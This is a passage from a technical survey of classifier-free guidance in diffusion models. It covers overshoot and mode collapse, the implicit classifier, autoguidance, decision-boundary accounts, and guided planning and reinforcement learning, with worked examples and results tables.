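Jiang and Ma tested it on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. All ten are equally common without the label. With the label, four neighbouring points are twice as common as the other six. Those four have the same label probability, so in the tilted distribution they stay equally common at every γ. Each test drew 200,000 samples with 50 DDIM steps and exact scores. The predicted and observed frequencies agreed to within about 2% in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The four favoured points did not stay equal:

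| γ | Rarest favoured point relative to the commonest, constant γ | The same, with γ varied over the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.193 | 0.898 |
| 9 | 0.099 | 0.808 |

At γ = 9, the sampler produced one favoured point ten times as often as another, although both fit the label equally well. It almost never produced the two favoured points at the ends of the group, next to the points that the label makes less common. The preference for the middle of the group comes from the path through the noisy samples and doesn't appear in the label probabilities of the finished samples, so I don't see how to describe it as stronger optimization for the label.

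The right-hand column uses a schedule that Jiang and Ma derived from their formula, which shifts guidance away from the noisiest steps. This schedule kept the four points much closer to equal. They then tried a refined version on three Stable Diffusion models with only eight sampling steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at γ = 23, it lowered the FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and colour saturation from 0.469 to 0.332, close to the 0.33 of real photographs. At γ = 7 the two FIDs were nearly equal. The formula doesn't uniquely determine this schedule, because the disagreement between the scores also changes with the noise level. With eight steps, some of the benefit may also come from smaller step errors.

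### Overshoot, edges and dimension

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, study mixtures in which each label has one Gaussian cluster. If the cluster centres point in sufficiently unrelated directions, adding guidance never lowers the label probability of the output. They also prove that guidance lowers the entropy of the DDIM output, so the samples become less varied. When three clusters lie on a line, however, the label probability begins to behave differently once guidance passes a certain strength, and Wu and colleagues advise caution in choosing the guidance scale.

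Real data usually have limits, such as the range of possible pixel values. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) proved a result for classes confined to bounded regions: stronger guidance concentrates the samples at the boundary of the class's region instead of where the class is most common. An intuitive explanation is that guidance overshoots while the noise is high. Suppose that the finished samples of one class lie between 4 and 6, and those of the other between −6 and −4. At high noise, guidance can push a sample for the first class far beyond 6. Later, when the label is no longer in doubt, the guidance term fades and the ordinary score brings the sample back to the nearest data, at the outer edge of 6.

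Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result for two clusters in many dimensions. As Pfrommer and colleagues summarise it, guidance overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance in any finite number of dimensions, but both errors vanish as the number of dimensions grows, so in the limit guided sampling recovers the plain conditional distribution. Images have many pixels, yet guidance changes them visibly, so this limit can't fully explain how guidance behaves in image models. Pixels are far from independent, and a text prompt is harder to satisfy than a choice between two clusters.

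A single label can also cover several modes, or regions where samples are common, as "dog" covers many breeds and poses. For this case, Jin and colleagues (2026) divide guided sampling into three stages, which Jiang and Ma list as a shift in direction, a separation of the modes and a concentration. This suggests that the same γ has different effects early and late in a run, which is consistent with the benefit of varying γ on the circle.

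### A closed form with several modes

All these results assume exact scores. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that guidance could improve images either because the exact guided distribution looks better than the real one or because guidance keeps samples away from regions where the learned scores are poor. They illustrate the second possibility with a label that has one dominant cluster and a small network that learned the score well only near it. Without guidance, sampling away from that cluster was less accurate with the learned scores than with exact scores. At γ = 3, both samplers concentrated on the dominant cluster, and the difference between them shrank.

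Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the two scores differ in quality. Because unconditional samples tend to be poor, they approximate the unconditional distribution with a single Gaussian, N(m, S), with mean m and covariance S. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians that share the covariance S and whose centres are all the same distance from m, measured relative to S. For this model they derive the density of deterministic guided samples, which they believe is the first closed-form solution for a label with several modes.

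The derivation starts from a sampler with the wrong initial noise. If the initial noise had covariance γS instead of S, guided sampling would end in a mixture with every centre γ times as far from m and every covariance γ times as large. The real initial noise is narrower. In one dimension with S = 1, the ratio of the correct to the wrong density at initial noise z is

√γ · exp( −(γ − 1) · z² / (2γ) )

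A deterministic sampler preserves this ratio along each path, so the ratio is also the weight of the finished sample that starts from z. This weight is largest at z = 0. Guidance therefore magnifies the differences between each mode and the unconditional mean, and also favours samples near the one generated from z = 0.

For example, if there are two modes at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1), then at γ = 3 the magnified modes are centred on −9 and 9 and have variance 3. The weight makes these modes lopsided. Relative to the magnified mixture, a point one standard deviation below 9 has about seven times the weight of a point one standard deviation above it. The median of the right-hand mode is 8.1, compared with 3 without guidance.

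Such a large shift depends on a poor unconditional model. N(0, 1) gives almost no probability to the region around 3 where half of the labelled samples lie, so the two distributions could not both come from one joint distribution of samples and labels. In the Gaussian example, the two distributions do come from one joint distribution, and the mean for label 1 only moves from 1 to 2.

For the same model, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a limit on the collapse towards the zero-noise sample. The weight never falls off faster than a Gaussian centred on that sample with covariance S · γ/(γ − 1). This is always wider than S, so even a very large γ cannot concentrate the distribution at one point. But the bound assumes that the conditional modes are as wide as the unconditional distribution, which they call unrealistic. In the Gaussian example, the unconditional distribution has twice the variance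 of the conditional one, and the DDIM variance of 2^(1−γ) shrinks to zero as γ grows.

They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B and in models they trained on ImageNet. They grouped the samples for each prompt or class into clusters and measured how guidance moved them. Samples moved outwards along the line from the unconditional mean to each cluster's centre at γ = 12, and showed no net movement along random directions. This is weak evidence, because they drew the line to where the guided samples ended up. The clusters also became lopsided in the predicted direction, which is stronger evidence.

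The strongest test compares guided images with the zero-noise sample. Starting from zero noise gave images full of artefacts, so Pfrommer and colleagues removed only the coarse patterns from the initial noise. They chose prompts for which FLUX images split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as an animal facing left or right, or two colours of flower. They then generated images from the same 512 initial noises at increasing guidance scales. The share of images that matched the zero-noise version grew with γ, but the other version still appeared. A vision-language model sorted the images, and the prompts were selected for their even split. Still, the result resembles the one on the circle, since guidance favoured one version even though the prompt specified neither.

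### What guidance reliably improves

Jiao and colleagues show that, despite these distortions, guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) for the random sampler with exact scores and very small steps. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) had already proved this by tracking 1/p(c|x) from step to step.

By Bayes' rule, 1/p_t(c|x) equals p_t(x) / (p_t(x|c) · p(c)). During plain conditional sampling this quantity changes at random, but its expected value stays the same from one step to the next. Guidance adds a push of (γ − 1) · δ · g to each step, where g is again the gradient of log p_t(c|x). The gradient of 1/p_t(c|x) is −g / p_t(c|x), so the push changes the reciprocal on average by

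−(γ − 1) · δ · |g|² / p_t(c|x)

This is never positive for γ above 1. The fresh noise is the same with and without guidance, so it adds nothing further to first order in δ. The reductions add up over the run.

Jiao and colleagues explain that the reciprocal 1/p(c|x) is the natural quantity here because reweighting the conditional distribution by it gives back the unconditional distribution. Subtracting the unconditional score therefore pushes samples away from a version of the labelled data in which poor examples of the label count for more. In the Gaussian example with c = 0, plain conditional sampling gives an expected reciprocal 1.41 times the smallest possible value, and guided DDPM at γ = 3 gives one 1.11 times that value.

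Guided samples can overshoot and lose variety even when the guarantee holds. A sample pushed to the far side of its class, away from the other classes, can have a high label probability while being unlike most real members of its class. A lower average reciprocal also doesn't imply a higher average probability. If 90% of samples have a label probability of 0.99 and the rest have 0.01, the average reciprocal is 10.9 and the average probability is 0.89. If every sample has a probability of 0.5, the average reciprocal falls to 2, but the average probability also falls, to 0.5.

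Li and Jiao stress that guidance can also make individual samples worse. In their example, one label has samples from N(0, 1), and the other has samples from an equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). For the second label, guidance pushes samples away from zero on both sides. Suppose a run would have ended at −2 without guidance but spent its early steps on the positive side. Guidance would push it to the right during those steps, and with the same random noise it might end at −0.5 instead, where the probability of the second label is 0.41 rather than 0.70.

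They ran 10,000 trials at each of several guidance strengths up to γ = 11 and compared the label probabilities with those of unguided runs. They did the same on ImageNet with 20 samples for each of the thousand classes, using a standard image classifier to estimate the probabilities. The average reciprocal of the label probability fell as guidance increased in both experiments, but some samples had a lower label probability with guidance than without it.

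## What the implicit classifier represents

Classifier-free guidance tends to remove samples with a low label probability, although none of its networks outputs a label probability. Ho and Salimans call the method's classifier implicit because it would follow from Bayes' rule if the conditional and unconditional models were both exact. Later papers interpret the difference between the two score estimates as a gap in quality between two models, a contrast between class features and common ones, or a push away from decision boundaries. Some are special cases of Bayes' rule, and others apply only because real networks are inexact.

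### How labels go with samples

With exact scores, the implicit classifier is identical to an ideal noise-aware classifier. It measures how strongly labels are associated with samples in the training data. Suppose every picture with a certain watermark has the caption "corgi". The watermark then makes the label certain, so guidance towards "corgi" can push a noisy sample towards showing the watermark, even though the watermark doesn't make the dog look any more like a corgi.

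A sample can have a label probability close to 1 even when it has been pushed past the typical examples of its class, because the label probability doesn't measure how typical a sample is.

By Bayes' rule, the density ratio p_t(x|c) / p_t(x) equals p_t(c|x) / p(c), so it can't exceed 1/p(c). With a thousand equally common labels, its logarithm is at most 6.9. The guidance term is the gradient of this logarithm with respect to x, so at a fixed noise level, its line integral between two noisy samples equals the change in log p_t(c|x), whatever the path. From a sample where the label has probability 1/1000 to one where it is certain, the integral is 6.9. If the integral of an estimated guidance term depends on the path, that term can't be the gradient of any classifier's log-probability.

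### Learned scores need not be gradients

A separate classifier outputs a probability, and differentiating its logarithm always gives a gradient. A denoising network outputs one number per pixel directly, and Ho and Salimans argue that these numbers may not be the gradient of any single function, because nothing in the network's architecture forces them to be. The same is true of the difference between two such outputs.

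Suppose an image has only two pixels, x and y, and the estimated guidance term equals the correct one plus an error of (−0.5y, 0.5x), which circulates around the origin. The estimated change in log-probability from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then depends on the route. If one goes right and then up, the error adds nothing on the first leg, where y is 0, and 0.5 on the second, where x is 1. If one goes up and then right, it adds nothing on the first leg, where x is 0, and −0.5 on the second, where y is 1. The two results differ by 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in the probability.

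A local test can detect such errors. In a gradient field, the derivative of the y-component with respect to x equals the derivative of the x-component with respect to y. For the swirl, these derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5. For an image model, one would compute the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all input pixels and check how far it is from symmetric. Ho and Salimans argue from the architecture and don't report such a measurement, so their argument shows that a trained network can depart from a gradient field, but not by how much. The true score is a gradient, so the departure should shrink as the network gets closer to it.

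"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" also concludes that CFG's steps do not resemble classifier gradients at all. This conclusion is too strong, because a vector field can fail the symmetry test and still be very close to a gradient.

Departing from a gradient field doesn't necessarily damage the samples. If the noisy samples follow a round Gaussian centred on the origin, the swirl moves them along circles of equal density, so with very small steps the distribution doesn't change. Conversely, a guidance term can be a gradient without pointing the right way. The rippled classifier 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a valid gradient field, but that field is useless for guidance.

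The claims that CFG has an implicit classifier and that it has none conflict only if both are meant literally and refer to trained networks. Even then, there may be a classifier whose gradient is close to the difference between the learned conditional and unconditional scores.

### Classifying images by denoising error

A conditional diffusion model can also serve as a classifier without any guidance. Clark and Jaini used text-to-image models this way in 2023, as did *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. In the basic procedure, you add noise to an image many times at different levels, have the network predict the noise with each candidate label, and choose the label with the lowest average error. A noisy picture of a corgi should be easier to denoise with the label "corgi" than with the label "teapot".

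For exact networks, the errors determine the label probability. In the units where noise of variance v is added to an unshrunk x_0,

log( p(c|x_0) / p(c) ) = ½ · ∫ ( E|ε − unconditional ε̂|² − E|ε − conditional ε̂|² ) dv / v

The averages are over the noise ε added to this one image, and the integral runs over all noise levels. A label is more probable than usual for an image if it helps the network predict the noise.

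The formula holds in the Gaussian example. For the label 1 and a finished sample at 2, the integral gives 0.847, so the label should be e^0.847 = 2.33 times as probable as it is overall. The ratio can also be calculated directly. Given a finished sample at 2, the label follows N(1, ½), whose density at 1 is 0.564. The overall density of the label 1 is 0.242, and 0.564/0.242 = 2.33.

Earlier work gave reasons to expect little from such a classifier. Ho and Salimans cite Grandvalet and Bengio's finding that classifiers trained directly generally outperform those derived from generative models, even in artificial cases where the generative model has exactly the right form. They also cite Grünwald and Langford, who showed that classifiers obtained by Bayes' rule can be inconsistent if the model has the wrong form, meaning that more data need not lead to the best classifier the model could express.

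If a diffusion model classifies well despite this, its predictions must contain a lot of information about the label. However, good classification doesn't show that the guidance term points in the right direction. Classification compares the conditional errors across labels, and the unconditional error cancels because it is the same for every label. Guidance subtracts the unconditional prediction at every step, so a network with a useless null-label output could classify perfectly and still guide badly. This is a realistic concern, because the fine-tuned models that Phunyaphibarn and colleagues studied had poor null-label outputs.

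Errors in the conditional predictions can also go unnoticed in classification. Suppose the labels affect only the first pixel, and every conditional prediction has the same error e in the second pixel. This error changes every label's squared error by the same amount, so the ranking of the labels stays the same. But the guided prediction contains the error multiplied by γ, or 7e at γ = 7. Classification also uses noisy versions of real images, whereas a guided sampler may overshoot into regions where the network had hardly any training data.

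### A better model against a worse one

The null label removes information about the class, and it also tends to give poorer images. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) argues that this gap in quality is why CFG makes images look better.

Karras and colleagues start with a two-dimensional data set whose two classes form narrow, branching shapes. Without guidance, a small conditional network produced many stray samples between the branches. They attribute the strays to the training loss, which penalises a model heavily for missing any of the training data, so a network with limited capacity spreads its density too widely. CFG with γ = 4 removed the strays, but it also emptied whole branches near the other class.

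A push towards the label explains the empty branches, but not why the samples also moved towards the core of the remaining branches. According to Karras and colleagues, this happens because the unconditional network has a harder task and usually gets only a small share of the training, so it spreads its density even more widely than the conditional network does. The ratio of the conditional to the unconditional density then falls with distance from the data, so its gradient points inwards. They describe the guidance term as increasing a hypothetical classifier's probability that the sample came from the better model.

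A one-dimensional example shows how this can correct errors. Suppose the real samples follow N(0, 1), the better model has learned N(0, 1.2) and the worse one N(0, 2). At zero noise, the two learned scores are −0.833x and −0.5x, while the correct score is −x. Extrapolating from the worse score past the better one with γ = 1.5 gives

−0.5x + 1.5 · (−0.833x + 0.5x) = −x

which is exactly right. At high noise the best γ is only 1.25, so a constant scale can't correct every noise level.

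Karras and colleagues' autoguidance isolates this effect. It replaces the unconditional model with a smaller, less trained version of the main model and gives both models the same label. If both were exact, their outputs would be equal and guidance would do nothing, so any effect must come from the difference in their errors. For the main model EDM2-S, the guiding model was one size smaller and had one-sixteenth of the training. The guiding model added 3.6% to the training compute.

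They measured image quality on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels using FID and a similar distance based on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Lower is better for both, and they tuned the guidance scale separately for each metric.

| Model | Guidance | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | none | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| EDM2-S | CFG | 2.23 | 52.32 |
| EDM2-S | CFG at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 46.25 |
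| EDM2-S | autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 |
| EDM2-XXL | none | 1.91 | 42.84 |
| EDM2-XXL | CFG | 1.81 | 33.09 |
| EDM2-XXL | autoguidance | 1.25 | 24.18 |
| EDM2-S, unconditional | none | 11.67 | 209.53 |
| EDM2-S, unconditional | autoguidance | 3.86 | 90.39 |

Autoguidance beat CFG for both sizes and on both measures. The unconditional model improved most, although it had no label to guide it. Because the two measures agree, it is less likely that the method merely exploits the image classifier used to compute FID.

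For guidance to help, the two models have to make similar mistakes. To test this, Karras and colleagues damaged copies of EDM2-S by different amounts and used the more damaged copy to guide the less damaged one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, raised the FID from 2.56 to 4.98 at a rate of 5% and to 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% copy with the 10% copy brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked for copies that received input images with 10% and 20% too much noise. It did not help when one copy had dropout and the other had noisier inputs.

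The best guidance scales in the two successful tests were 2.25 and 2.00, close to the value of 2 that simple extrapolation predicts. If doubling the damage doubles the error, the better copy has error e and the worse copy has error 2e. At γ = 2, the guided output then has error 2e + 2 · (e − 2e) = 0.

However, artificially damaging a model did not produce a useful guide for the undamaged model, and neither did training the guiding model on less data. Shortening the guiding model's training mattered most. A full-size guiding model with less training gave an FID of 1.51, compared with 2.13 for a smaller model with full training.

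*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes using the main model as its own guide by running it a second time with dropout on. This can only work if dropout causes errors similar to those the model already makes, which was not the case in the earlier experiments. *Self-Guidance* (2024) lists other methods that produce the worse prediction by disturbing the sample, the network's attention maps or the noise level given to the network.

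In *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*, Han, Zhang and Wang (2026) weaken the label instead of removing it. They replace the null prompt, which they partly blame for CFG's failures on prompts that combine several requirements, with a degraded version of the user's prompt. By Bayes' rule, if the scores are exact, subtracting the score for the degraded prompt c′ from the score for the full prompt c leaves the gradient of log( p_t(c|x) / p_t(c′|x) ), so the implicit classifier favours samples that fit the full prompt better than the degraded one.

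Autoguidance shows that a gap in quality between a model and its guide is enough to improve images. It doesn't show how much of CFG's improvement comes from that gap, and it can't explain how CFG selects a class. Karras and colleagues found that both methods improved images from the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF, but CFG simplified them towards a standard depiction while autoguidance preserved more of their style and complexity. This comparison rests on example images, and they had no earlier snapshots of the model to use as the guide. Pfrommer and colleagues intend their model of guided samples to cover autoguidance as well as CFG.

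### Class features and common features

To see which image features guidance changes, Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, study linear diffusion models, whose predicted finished sample is a linear function of the noisy one. Such a model is exact for Gaussian data, and for other data it captures only the mean and the covariance. Let m_c and m_u be the means of the class and of the whole data set. In the formula on their poster, *Towards Understanding the Mechanism of CFG*, the difference between the two predictions of the finished sample is, for γ = 1,

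(A_c − A_u) · (x − m_c) + (I − A_u) · (m_c − m_u)

Here I is the identity matrix, and A_c and A_u are the shrunken covariance matrices of the class and the whole data set. A direction in which the data have variance s gets the factor s/(s + v), so the model keeps most of the sample's deviation where the data vary a lot and little where they don't.

The second part of the formula shifts the mean, roughly from the data set's average image towards the class's. The first part depends on the individual sample. It splits into positive components, along which the class varies more than the data set as a whole, and negative components, along which it varies less. Guidance amplifies the sample's deviation from the class mean along the positive components and suppresses it along the negative ones. Li and colleagues interpret the positive components as class-specific features and the negative ones as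 generic features of the unconditional data.

Suppose v = 1 and the two means coincide. In one direction, the class has variance 4 and the whole data set has variance 1, so the factors are 0.8 for the class and 0.5 for the data set. Guidance with γ = 3 gives 0.5 + 3 · 0.3 = 1.4, which puts the predicted finished sample 1.4 times as far from the mean as the noisy sample. In another direction, the variances are swapped and the result is 0.8 − 3 · 0.3 = −0.1, so the deviation shrinks to a tenth of its size and changes sign.

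The idea comes from contrastive principal component analysis (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which finds patterns that are enriched in one data set relative to another. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, names the 2018 paper as the key inspiration for this line of work on CFG.

In the Gaussian example, with a noisy sample at 3, noise variance 9 and label 1, the mean shift is +0.818 and the other part is −0.164. Dividing their sum, 0.655, by the noise variance gives the guidance term of +0.073. The other part has no positive component because each class varies less than the whole population.

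The linear formula is therefore Bayes' rule for two Gaussians, but its implicit classifier can be wrong far from the data. Along a positive component, the log density ratio keeps growing with distance from the mean, while for real labels it can't exceed log(1/p(c)). The linear model can exceed this limit because it replaces the whole population with a single Gaussian that is too narrow in that direction.

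Li and colleagues found that, in trained image models, linear guidance resembles real CFG over a broad range of noise levels but diverges from it when little noise is left. At these low noise levels, they take the covariances from the derivatives of the denoising network, which reflect how the finished samples compatible with the current noisy sample vary. They report that guidance using these covariances can produce effects similar to those of CFG. The linear account is therefore more convincing for an image's overall structure, which forms early, than for its fine detail.

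The formula also shows what autoguidance has in common with CFG. Two models trained on the same class have roughly the same mean, so the mean shift is small. If the worse model has too much variance in every direction, all the components are negative and guidance pulls the sample inwards.

### Decision boundaries

Classes are hardest to tell apart at a decision boundary, where a classifier gives two labels equal probability. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, conclude that both kinds of guidance work by pushing samples away from these boundaries. The version published in 2026 limits this finding to one-dimensional data and presents its image experiments as validation.

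They first question a step in Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation, which assumes that noise is added to labelled and unlabelled samples in the same way. They ask why a conditional denoising process should behave like an unconditional one. But the assumption is about adding noise, which ignores the label by construction, not about removing noise.

Their experiment does show a difference in the sampling paths, however. They used pairs of narrow clusters centred at ±1, ±0.5 and ±0.1, and generated 20,000 samples with a conditional model, then again from the same initial noise with an unconditional model plus a classifier. Since the derivation is valid for exact networks and small steps, the difference must come from learning errors or step size.

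Zhao and Schwing then kept the initial noise and the unconditional model fixed and changed only the classifier. With a linear classifier and γ = 1, many samples ended up in the wrong cluster. A nonlinear classifier produced quite different paths. Larger scales bent the paths away from the boundary at zero, and so did CFG. CFG at a scale of 2.5 bent them more than classifier guidance at 4, which Zhao and Schwing tentatively attribute to training with label dropout.

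Exact scores also produce a push of this kind. Take clusters at −1 and 1, at a noise level where each has a total variance of 1, and guide towards the right-hand label:

| Position of the noisy sample | Probability of the right-hand label | Guidance term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The guidance term points to the right everywhere, so it pushes a sample on the right of zero away from the boundary, while a sample on the left has to move towards the boundary and cross it. The push is weakest where the label is already clear. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) derives a similar result for data with several class means. In its model, guidance changes the predicted finished sample in proportion to the target class mean minus a weighted average of the class means, where each weight is the probability of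 that class given the noisy sample. Guidance stops when this average reaches the target mean.

Zhao and Schwing test their interpretation on real images indirectly, through a second network that moves each generated sample towards one of its nearest neighbours in the training data. Their reasoning is that poor samples lie mainly near decision boundaries, so the correction should mostly affect samples there. On CIFAR-10, they trained one such network for all guidance scales and applied it to the output of two generative models:

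| Base model | Guidance scale | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 1.25 | 6.15 | 6.25 |
| Flow matching | 1.5 | 13.10 | 8.04 |
| Flow matching | 2.75 | 46.37 | 22.69 |
| EDM | 1.75 | 5.10 | 5.72 |
| EDM | 4 | 16.34 | 7.49 |

The correction helped at high scales and slightly hurt at the lowest, which fits the paper's account poorly. Without extra guidance, the EDM model had an FID of 1.85, so most of the error at high scales came from the guidance itself. If guidance pushes samples away from the boundaries, the samples at high scales should have been further from them than those without extra guidance. A network that pulls samples towards real images would also correct overshoot, or any other departure from the data. A more direct test would be to measure how far the samples lie from a classifier's decision boundary and check whether the worst ones are closest to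 it.

### Which explanations can be true together

If the networks were exact, the label probability would still exist and could be recovered from denoising errors. Its gradient would push samples across the decision boundary and then further from it. For Gaussian data, this gradient would take the form of a contrast between class features and common features. These accounts are compatible because they all describe the same gradient.

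If both networks were exact, they would not differ in quality and their scores would have no curl. In trained networks, these errors add to the label gradient, and the guidance scale multiplies the errors along with the gradient. Karras and colleagues' account is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule, but the two are competing explanations of why guided images look better. The improvement in FID from a little guidance favours their account, since exact networks would have the best FID at γ = 1. The large gains in drawing the requested objects, colours and positions are harder to explain without label information.

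### When the label means "better than average"

The label probability measures quality only if the label itself indicates quality. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses such a label in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions that bring reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. An action's advantage is how much more future reward it is expected to bring than the policy's average action in that state.

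CFGRL learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. It labels an action 1 if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns to generate actions from noise, given the state and the label, which is dropped a tenth of the time. To act, CFGRL samples using ordinary CFG with the label set to 1. With exact scores, the guidance term is the gradient of the log-probability that the noisy action will turn out at least as good as average, so it points towards improvement.

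Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying a policy's probabilities by any non-negative function that increases with the advantage gives a policy at least as good. Raising this function to the power γ gives another improved policy. They treat guidance with scale γ as a way to sample from this policy, but in general this is exact only at γ = 1.

The mismatch is clear with a yes-or-no label, whose function is 1 for good actions and 0 for the rest. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so the ideal policy is the same for every γ. Frans and colleagues note this, but report that changing γ could still improve performance.

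Overshoot is one possible reason. Suppose the actions follow N(0, 1) and the advantage of an action equals its value. The ideal policy keeps only the positive actions, which average 0.80. The guidance term always pushes toward larger actions, so DDIM sampling from the same initial noise produces a larger action at γ = 3 than at γ = 1, and the average exceeds 0.80. This helps here because larger actions are better. If a moderate action were best, overshoot could make the policy worse, since the label doesn't distinguish slightly good actions from very good ones.

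Compared with other ways of turning the same advantage estimates into a policy, CFGRL had the highest average success rate, or tied for it, on 13 of 17 simulated tasks, though the results varied a lot between the four training runs. Performance rose with the guidance scale up to a point and then broke down.

CFGRL also works without estimates of advantage if the label is a goal that the recorded behaviour later reached. Plain conditional sampling then imitates the actions that led to the goal. The label probability is the chance that an action leads to the goal, so it already measures how good the action is for reaching it, and in this case the ideal policy does depend on γ. Fixing γ at 3 instead of 1 raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-maze task and from 13% to 37% in a task of moving a cube using camera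 images, but it stayed at zero on some of the hardest puzzles.

All of these tests were in simulation. When the labels come from a learned estimate of advantage, the implicit classifier also inherits that estimate's mistakes, so guidance pushes towards actions wrongly labelled as good.

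## Whether the objective can be separated and swapped

Changing the label in CFGRL changed its goal, and changing the prompt in a text-to-image model changes the image, so guidance seems to supply an objective that a user can exchange. This exchangeability involves three separate properties. An update is additive if it is the sum of a base score and a guidance term. The term is replaceable if a user can substitute another one without retraining the base model, and the replacement is reliable if the resulting samples meet the new target.

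Any model's score can be written as another model's score plus a correction, because the two differ by some vector at each point. For example, the score of a model fine-tuned on corgis is its old score plus a correction, although no part of the model computes that correction. Additivity is therefore of little use unless the sampler computes the added term separately. Classifier guidance does this with a second network and classifier-free guidance with a second run of the same network, so both are additive in the useful sense. Whether their terms are replaceable and reliable must be determined partly by experiment.

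### One planner, several tasks

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) trained a diffusion model called Diffuser on recorded behaviour from simulated environments. Each sample is a whole plan, an array in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. Many earlier planners learned to predict the next state and passed these predictions to an optimiser. The optimiser tended to exploit errors in the predictions, and its plans often looked like adversarial examples. Diffuser generates states and actions together, so planning is almost the same as sampling.

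Janner and colleagues train the diffusion model without rewards. To introduce them, they give each time step a yes-or-no variable for whether it is optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the step's reward. The log-probability that every step is optimal is then the total reward, or return, J. The weight on finished plans is W = exp(J), and the classifier's gradient becomes the gradient of J.

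A separate network, the return predictor, estimates J from noisy plans. It has the structure of the first half of the diffusion model with a linear layer at the end, and it trains on the same recordings. Diffuser then acts as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill a whole plan with random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model to get the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next denoising step.
3. Shift the mean by α · Σ · ∇J(μ), where α is the guidance strength, and draw the less noisy plan.
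4. Overwrite the plan's first state with the observed state.
5. Repeat from line 2 until the noise is gone, execute the first action, and start again.

A return predictor that minimises squared error learns the average return J of the finished plans compatible with a noisy plan. The exact guidance term instead uses the logarithm of the average of exp(J) over those plans. When the returns follow a Gaussian, the two quantities differ by half the variance of the return, so their gradients agree only if this variance is the same for all noisy plans.

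Janner and colleagues handle goals in a maze differently, treating them as inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture. After every denoising step, the sampler overwrites the start and goal in the plan with the specified ones, and the diffusion model fills in the route between them. This method uses no gradient or added term.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* reports scores for all three ways of setting a target. A reference expert scores 100 in the maze and locomotion tasks, and a perfectly executed stack scores 100 in block stacking.

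| Task | How the target enters | Diffuser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, same goal every time | Overwriting | 119.5 | 47.0 |
| Maze, new goal in each episode | Overwriting | 129.4 | 21.5 |
| Stack blocks as high as possible | No guidance | 58.7 | 24.4 |
| Stack blocks in a given order | Two guidance terms | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| Rearrange blocks | Two guidance terms | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Locomotion | Return predictor | 77.5 | 78.9 |

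The mazes give a reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. Diffuser handled changing goals with the same trained model, which shows that a target can be replaced without an additive term. The score of IQL, a reinforcement-learning method, dropped from 47.0 to 16.9 when the goals changed, even though Janner and colleagues had adapted it to take the goal as an input. But the training data consist of trips between random locations, so the new goals were destinations already covered in training.

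Block stacking is a better test of guidance terms. One diffusion model was trained on 10,000 demonstrations from a planning program, and only the guidance changed between tasks. The first term came from a classifier, trained on the same demonstrations, that recognises whether block A is on top of block B. The second term is a formula that penalises lack of contact between the robot arm and block A during the first 64 time steps, so it needed no training.

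The guided tasks scored 45.6 and 58.9, compared with 58.7 for stacking without guidance. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that many failures came from the base model rather than from the swap. The unguided result shows that Diffuser builds towers with no objective added, because the demonstrations contain towers. Janner and colleagues call the model independent of the reward function, which is true of its training loss. But its training data already make some outcomes more likely, and guidance shifts this bias without removing it.

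The locomotion tasks test guidance towards a high return, but not swapping, because each environment has a single reward. Diffuser averaged 77.5, while plain imitation of the recordings averaged 51.9. Diffuser improved on imitation from 18.1 to 93.6 on one Hopper data set, but only from 42.6 to 42.8 on one HalfCheetah data set. The guidance strength α was 0.1 on every task except one, which needed 0.0001. A new task can therefore require a thousandfold change in strength even when the diffusion model stays the same.

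Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser only to predict states inside a conventional planner. The planner did no better than random, so what Diffuser learned about the environment was hard to use outside its own sampling process.

### When swapped goals fail

Overwriting ensures that the goal appears in the plan, but the route may still pass through a wall. *AdaptDiffuser* (2023) shows that Diffuser failed to find a feasible plan for one of the longest routes in the large maze. AdaptDiffuser found one after further training the diffusion model on selected plans that the model had generated. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) instead guides sampling away from plans that a learned detector rates as infeasible, which improved Diffuser's score on five of six tasks. In both papers, the goal was easy to replace, but the plans became more reliable only after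 extra training of the base model or a second network.

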